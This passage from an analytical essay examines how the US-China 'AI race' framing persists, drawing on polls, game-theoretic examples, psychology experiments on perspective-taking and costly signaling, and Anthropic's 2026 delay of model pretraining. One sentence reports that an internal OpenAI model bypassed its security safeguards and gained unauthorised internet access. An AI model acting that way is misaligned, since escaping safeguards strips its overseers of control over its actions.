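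Politicians who call for cooperation instead can be attacked for it. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a panel with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project said that politicians who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Sanders is known as a dissenter and has little to lose, but a junior official who saw the reaction might well decide to keep quiet.

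Unequal blame for mistakes is enough to make officials sound more certain than they are. Suppose ten officials put the chance that China is racing to AGI at 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50%. Each can either warn of a race in public or express doubt, and wrongly expressing doubt brings six times as much blame as wrongly warning. Warning is then the safer choice for any official who puts the chance above about 14%. Eight of the ten would warn, although none of them thinks a race is more likely than not, and listeners would hear something close to a consensus.

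Voters don't seem to impose this penalty. In an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, most preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean giving up the lead to China, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Another poll had a similar result, but its sponsor was a campaign group for artists and musicians that wants limits on AI (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*).

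Voters do care about the lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans surveyed rated the importance of their country leading the world in AI at 6 or higher out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. But RAND did not ask what they would give up for the lead, and the Change Research poll suggests that most would not give up safety rules.

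Pressure from donors is easier to document. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund called Leading the Future in 2025. It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI. Candidates may fear that money more than they fear voters' opinions.

The penalty may also be smaller for people who already sound tough. Around the time of the Sanders panel, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. The week after the panel, The Wall Street Journal reported that he might lead official talks with China on AI, and by November he was publicly explaining the plans for them.

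The idea that the race framing lasts because officials fear looking weak is plausible but rests on a few anecdotes, since officials who hide their doubts leave no record of them. A researcher could test it by asking the same officials about China twice, once anonymously and once on the record. If the idea is right, they should express more doubt when anonymous.

### How talk of a race can start one

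Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the rhetoric of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet, partly because it could set one off. The process has four steps:

1. American leaders say that they are in a race with China for dominance.
2. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States will not hold back.
3. China speeds up, or its more cautious officials lose influence.
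4. Americans take this as proof that China was racing all along.

A fairly small change in confidence could be enough to start a race. In Grace's game with a 50% chance of doom, each side should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will. If Chinese leaders are 85% sure of American restraint, and a year of speeches about dominance lowers that to 75%, they should build. Americans who see them building should then build too, and will feel that events have proved them right.

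Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. They argue that it creates a self-sustaining security dilemma, because each side's investments give the other new evidence of a race.

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a clear example of the first step. It opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, told a journalist that a Chinese participant there said this opening made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported secondhand, but it shows how the third step could begin without any decision to build AGI, because cautious Chinese officials would find it harder to win arguments at home.

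Chinese policy has sometimes moved in the direction the theory predicts. In 2023 regulators dropped a plan to make companies get a licence before offering generative AI to the public, though they kept strict rules on content. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* links the reversal to China's own wish to compete, and quotes a Chinese computer scientist who called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers.

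It is hard to blame American words for such changes, however, because the Chinese government had its own ambitions. American alarm grew out of China's 2017 plan, and in October 2018 Xi Jinping was already telling officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. A writer in Beijing or Washington could start the story with something the other country did, whether an American speech or the 2017 plan.

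The United States had also imposed chip controls, which would have given China a strong reason to make its own chips even if no American had ever used the word "race". Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American controls drive China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly including Taiwan. To separate the effect of the rhetoric from that of the controls, a researcher would need to find moments when American leaders changed their rhetoric but not their policies, and see whether Chinese officials responded.

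The fourth step seems to require very little evidence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1 the same day Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. David Sacks said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right. But R1 came from a private company, so it was weak evidence of the Chinese state's aims. Arbel and Tokson add that American progress helped DeepSeek. Four months earlier, OpenAI had released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, which showed competitors that the approach worked.

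Chinese companies compete at the frontier, so they will release more good models. Each release will be evidence of that competition, which is the true part of the race story, but many people will also take it as evidence for the rest of the story.

### Whether it lasts because it is accurate

A belief can be profitable and still be true. A roofer gains from telling a homeowner that the roof leaks, and sometimes it does. Arms companies likewise make money from both real and imaginary threats.

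NIPP argued in July 2026 that the rivalry is real. It says China knows it is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. It also says China expects Americans to obey any rules their government agrees to, while the Communist Party makes sure its own members don't, which NIPP compares to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. If NIPP is right, people talk about a race because there is one. But a country that only wanted to catch up commercially would also like its competitors to slow down, and the fear of cheating is mainly a reason to insist on inspections.

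A financial interest makes someone's testimony less informative. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that China is racing to AGI. A company seeking a military contract would probably say so in either case, perhaps 95% of the time if it were true and 90% if it were false. The company's claim should therefore raise the observer's estimate only to about 41%. The same claim from an analyst with nothing to gain, who would make it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false, should raise the estimate to about 73%.

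The same discount applies to sceptics' claims. Chinese laboratories that want American chips benefit if Americans stop worrying about those laboratories, and safety groups benefit if the race looks like a myth. Trump's allies made this argument when they called the September appeal for a slowdown self-serving. Amodei and Altman would lose time and money in a general slowdown, which makes the charge harder to sustain, but it would also relieve them of the pressure to keep up with each other.

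If the framing lasts because it is accurate, people who know more should be more convinced of it. RAND found that Americans who were more familiar with AI considered American leadership more important, but were neither more nor less worried about China taking the lead. It concluded that this worry reflects how people feel about China in general. The survey asked only how familiar people thought they were with applications such as ChatGPT, so it can't show whether knowing more about Chinese policy would change how worried people are. Specialists in East Asia would be better judges, and in Lin and Ralston's survey they considered China's overseas building programme less of a threat than other experts did.

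People who hold an accurate belief should be willing to act on it even when doing so hurts their interests. A chipmaker that warned about Chinese AI and stopped selling to China would be more persuasive than one that cited China only when it wanted to block a law.

An accurate belief should also lead to predictions that come true. Altman spoke of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI in 2017, and nine years later nobody has publicly shown that one exists. Anyone who still expects such a project could predict what it will look like and when it will be visible, for example a single state-run site that takes a large share of the country's advanced chips by the end of 2028. If that date passed with no sign of the site and they kept giving the same warning, something other than the evidence would be sustaining their belief.

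## What corrects a mistaken belief about a rival

People who want rivals to stop misjudging each other often advise them to imagine how the other side sees things. Casler and Groves's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* notes that Barack Obama stressed his willingness to consider issues from the Chinese or Iranian point of view, and that Joe Biden reportedly saw "strategic empathy" as essential to his foreign policy. The exercise takes little effort and doesn't need the rival's cooperation, but experiments suggest that it is unreliable.

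### Imagining the rival's point of view

Casler and Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans whether the United States should ratify a hypothetical treaty on climate change or nuclear proliferation. Some first considered the treaty from the point of view of the leader of China or India. On average, this changed their support only marginally. The effect was largest among independents and moderate Republicans, who hold less entrenched views than strong partisans and start out less favourable to treaties than Democrats. It came mostly from warmer feelings towards the other country rather than from careful reasoning about strategy. Warmer feelings might help a treaty to pass without giving people a more accurate idea of what the rival wants.

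Imagining the other side's view can also make people more aggressive. In 2024 Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek published parallel survey experiments on the security dilemma in China and the United States. In both countries they found the kind of thinking that drives the dilemma, and more of it among Chinese respondents. Taking the other country's perspective often shifted people's policy preferences towards escalation. According to the University of Hong Kong's summary of Quek's research, on its *Faculty members* page, the exercise can backfire when people feel their identity or goals are threatened. Landau-Wells (2024) reports in *Effort versus accuracy* that the same action by an adversary could lead participants to escalate or de-escalate, depending on what they already believed about that adversary.

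This makes sense if people base the imagined rival on their existing beliefs. If an American who thinks China wants to dominate the world imagines being its leader, he will probably imagine planning for domination. But escalation is not always a mistake. If the rival really is hostile, someone who sees its point of view clearly ought to be more worried.

In an experiment with 839 Americans, Landau-Wells tested how accurately people understand each other's fears. Half rated the harms, such as physical injury or financial loss, that they expected from climate change or illegal immigration. The other half guessed how people concerned about the issue would answer. Guessers who also thought the issue dangerous did better than chance. Those who didn't were less likely than someone answering at random to give a plausible set of answers, though their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random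 ones. They seem to have tried but misunderstood the people they were guessing about. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not help.

These were domestic issues, and nobody was trying to deceive anyone. Understanding a foreign rival's fears is presumably harder. An American official who sees nothing threatening in an American lead in AI could sincerely try to understand why it frightens Beijing and still get the reasons wrong.

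Reminding people of reasons for calm has not worked well either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran experiments in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or how each side can frighten the other. None of these reminders easily reduced people's sense of threat.

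In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College study, Abbe (2026) reviews research on how Americans and Chinese people judge each other. Abbe warns that imagining an adversary's perspective can amplify a conflict when people already feel threatened, and describes a "perspective paradox", in which competition makes accurate judgement more important and bias more likely. Abbe still considers it necessary to imagine the adversary's perspective, but recommends that officials also look for information that could prove them wrong. That requires people who know the other country, but few Americans speak a Chinese language, and travel between the two countries has fallen since 2020.

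Abbe's opening example shows the difference between imagining what a rival thinks and finding out. Urie Bronfenbrenner, a psychologist who spoke conversational Russian, visited the Soviet Union and talked to people there. He reported in 1961 that the Russians' distorted picture of Americans was "curiously similar" to the American picture of them. But ordinary Russians could not tell him what their government planned, and officials who knew might have lied.

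### Small steps, announced in advance

A government can also act first and watch how the rival responds. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one superpower begin a series of small conciliatory steps without waiting for a treaty. It would announce each step in advance, carry it out on schedule, and invite the other side to reciprocate without making that a condition. The other side should be able to verify each step, and none should weaken the country's ability to retaliate. The steps would become larger if the rival reciprocated. If the rival took advantage of them, the country would resist and could resume the series later.

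Osgood designed his schedule of concessions for a suspicious rival. Such a rival can easily dismiss a single concession as a trick or a sign of weakness, but a series that continues as promised, even without reciprocation, is harder to explain away.

In a study published in 1987, Scott Plous tested cooperative initiatives in a simulated arms race. He compared a Prisoner's Dilemma with a perceptual dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but each thinks the other would rather arm alone. The initiatives raised cooperation more in the perceptual dilemma.

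A rival's response to unilateral disarmament is evidence about whether the two sides are in a perceptual dilemma or a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a perceptual dilemma, a player who sees the other disarm can get its favourite outcome by disarming too, or its second favourite by arming. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the player gets its favourite outcome by arming and exploiting the other's disarmament.

A rival's response to a conciliatory step is imperfect evidence of its intentions, though. A peaceful rival may fail to respond because it didn't notice the step or because it credits its own pressure for the concession, as both superpowers did in the statements that Daniel Frei studied. A patient aggressor may match several small steps in the hope of exploiting a large one. A government therefore learns little when a rival fails to respond to a single step, and perhaps not much more when the rival matches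 it.

### Acts that a hostile rival would avoid

A friendly act is informative only if a hostile rival would have been less likely to do it. Hostile and peaceful governments can both make speeches about peace, so a speech does little to distinguish them. Dismantling the missiles needed for a first strike is more informative, because an aggressor would have to give up its plans, while a country that never meant to strike would lose much less.

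Some scholars, called offensive realists, doubt that useful signals of this kind exist. They argue that any step safe enough for a nervous, peaceful state to take is also safe enough for an aggressor to take as a disguise. The political scientist Andrew Kydd replied that an aggressor gives up more by taking such a step. Both states are equally harmed if the other side takes advantage of them, but the aggressor also loses a chance to take advantage of the other side. There should therefore always be some middle-sized step that a peaceful state would risk and an aggressor would not.

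Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's theory on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. For each two-round game, they paired two players at random and gave each one payoffs that made them peaceful or hostile. Players knew their own type but were told only the chance that the other was peaceful, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The table shows what a player could earn in the second round.

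| | Peaceful player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| **Only the other player cooperates** | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| **Neither cooperates** | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| **Only this player cooperates** | $0 | $0 |

The first round had the same payoffs, multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2. Suppose one partner in three is peaceful. If the two rounds are the same size, a hostile player who cooperates in the first gives up about 33 cents, whatever the partner does. Fooling a peaceful partner earns an extra 67 cents in the second round, but since only a third of partners are peaceful, the expected gain is about 22 cents. Pretending to be peaceful is therefore profitable only if the first round is less than two-thirds the size of the second. By a similar calculation, a peaceful player should risk cooperating as long as the first round is less than twice the size of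 the second. Between those limits, only peaceful players should cooperate.

Real players' behavior shifted in the direction Kydd predicted, but by much less. About half of all players were peaceful. When the first round was smallest, peaceful players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperating revealed little about whether a player was peaceful. That share rose to nearly 85% when the first round was largest, but most peaceful players wouldn't risk cooperating. Pairs of peaceful players did best after a middle-sized first round, but even then both cooperated in the second round only a little over 40% of the time.

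Initial trust also mattered more than Kydd had claimed. When the other player had a two-in-three chance of being peaceful, peaceful pairs cooperated in up to 54% of second rounds. When the chance was one in three, they cooperated in only 20% to 40%, even after middle-sized first rounds.

When cooperating first was the better choice, peaceful players still refused to do it 43% of the time. In one version of the game, for example, they could expect $0.91 if they began by cooperating and $0.65 if they didn't. Those who refused also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65% of the time compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

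Officials might calculate better than students, but they have a long and hostile history with their rivals. They also usually work in committees, and groups revise their first estimate of an adversary less than individuals do.

In Quek's experiments on threats, players who made a sacrifice to show their determination expected the other side to give way more than it did, according to HKU. Governments that make sacrifices to reassure a rival may similarly overestimate the effect. Quek also found that leaders lose public support if they enter a conflict after promising not to fight. A public promise of restraint should therefore be somewhat credible if the rival believes the leader's public would punish a broken promise.

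Inspection reveals what a rival is doing rather than what it wants, so it can help even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Agreeing to inspection can also signal peaceful intent, since a government planning to cheat has more to lose from it. Refusing is weaker evidence of intent, because even a peaceful government may fear that the inspectors will spy.

A country that is genuinely holding back may still fail to convince its rival if there are no inspections. The treaty banning biological weapons provided for no inspections, and Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat.

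### Anthropic's six-week delay

A recent example is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, so that the company could improve its security and the model's alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff off teams that make models more capable, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

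The delay is stronger evidence than a speech would be, because a company that cared only about winning would have been less likely to give up the staff and time. But such a company might still have done so if it was comfortably ahead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The company had also raised $81 billion in a record stock market flotation 11 days before the essay. A reputation for caution may be good for business, although shareholders who had just bought in might have preferred the model to come out sooner.

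Rivals were already moving toward slowing down before Amodei's announcement. Altman and Musk had welcomed his first call for a slowdown in September. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model bypassed its security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These proposals do not constrain OpenAI until somebody adopts them. OpenAI's delay came too early to be a response to Amodei's announcement, and Altman and Brockman's essay may owe little to it because they published within hours of him.

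Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). But a delay that matters a great deal to one company can have very little effect on an industry in which other companies keep working.

The delay may be worthwhile even if nobody copies it. Amodei argues that the risk from building AI depends on how carefully developers work, and rejects the idea that it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, six weeks of safety work could make Anthropic's own model less dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

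The delay has several weaknesses as a test of whether restraint can correct a rival's beliefs. By early December, rivals had had less than a week to respond. Osgood recommended a schedule of growing steps, but Anthropic did not make its delay part of one. Outsiders can't easily check what a company is training. In September Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Amodei has proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. These evaluators could confirm that a delay was real.

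The delay is an even weaker signal to China. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that, in the same essay, Amodei rejected a pause in AI development and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to win the race more carefully. Some Chinese observers were already suspicious. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai had described an earlier Anthropic initiative as part of a strategy to build a "safety narrative" that strengthens the company's market position.

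A more informative test would involve a company that was behind, since it would have more to lose by waiting. If that company announced a delay, let outsiders confirm it, and asked a named competitor to match it, the competitor's answer would be evidence about both companies.

### When the rival really is an aggressor

Conciliatory steps may encourage an aggressor, and Glaser (2024) notes in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it. A government that doesn't know whether its rival is greedy or merely frightened has to weigh the harm of conciliating a greedy state against the harm of trying to deter a frightened one.

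In Grace's game with a 50% chance of doom, a government that mistakes a peaceful rival for an aggressor ends up in a race in which each side loses 6, when both could have lost nothing. If it mistakes an aggressor for a peaceful rival, it holds back while the rival builds, and loses 10 instead of 6. The first mistake adds 6 to its loss and the second adds 4. But a government that had to choose once and for all should hold back only if it was more than 80% sure that the rival would too, because it would lose just 1 by building while the rival held back.

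A small step requires much less confidence. Suppose a step puts only a tenth as much at risk, so the loss is 0.4 if the rival ignores it, but it leads to mutual restraint if the rival responds. The step is then worth taking if the chance of a response is above about 6%.

The bet is worse if some aggressors only pretend to respond. If half of the responses are fake, and the cheating starts only after the other side has stopped completely, the chance of a response must be above about 29% for the bet to be worth making. If inspectors caught the cheating while only a tenth was at stake, that threshold would fall to 12.5%. All of these figures would be higher if defeat were worse than it is in Grace's game.

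A country can also keep its defences while it takes such steps, as Osgood intended, so it doesn't have to choose between reassuring a frightened rival and deterring an ambitious one. This is easier with nuclear weapons than with AI, because a country with thousands of warheads can give up a few and still retaliate. But if a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive, as Leopold Aschenbrenner feared, even a short delay might be very risky. Rivals would then have to begin with steps that don't slow either side down, such as letting each other's inspectors into a data centre.
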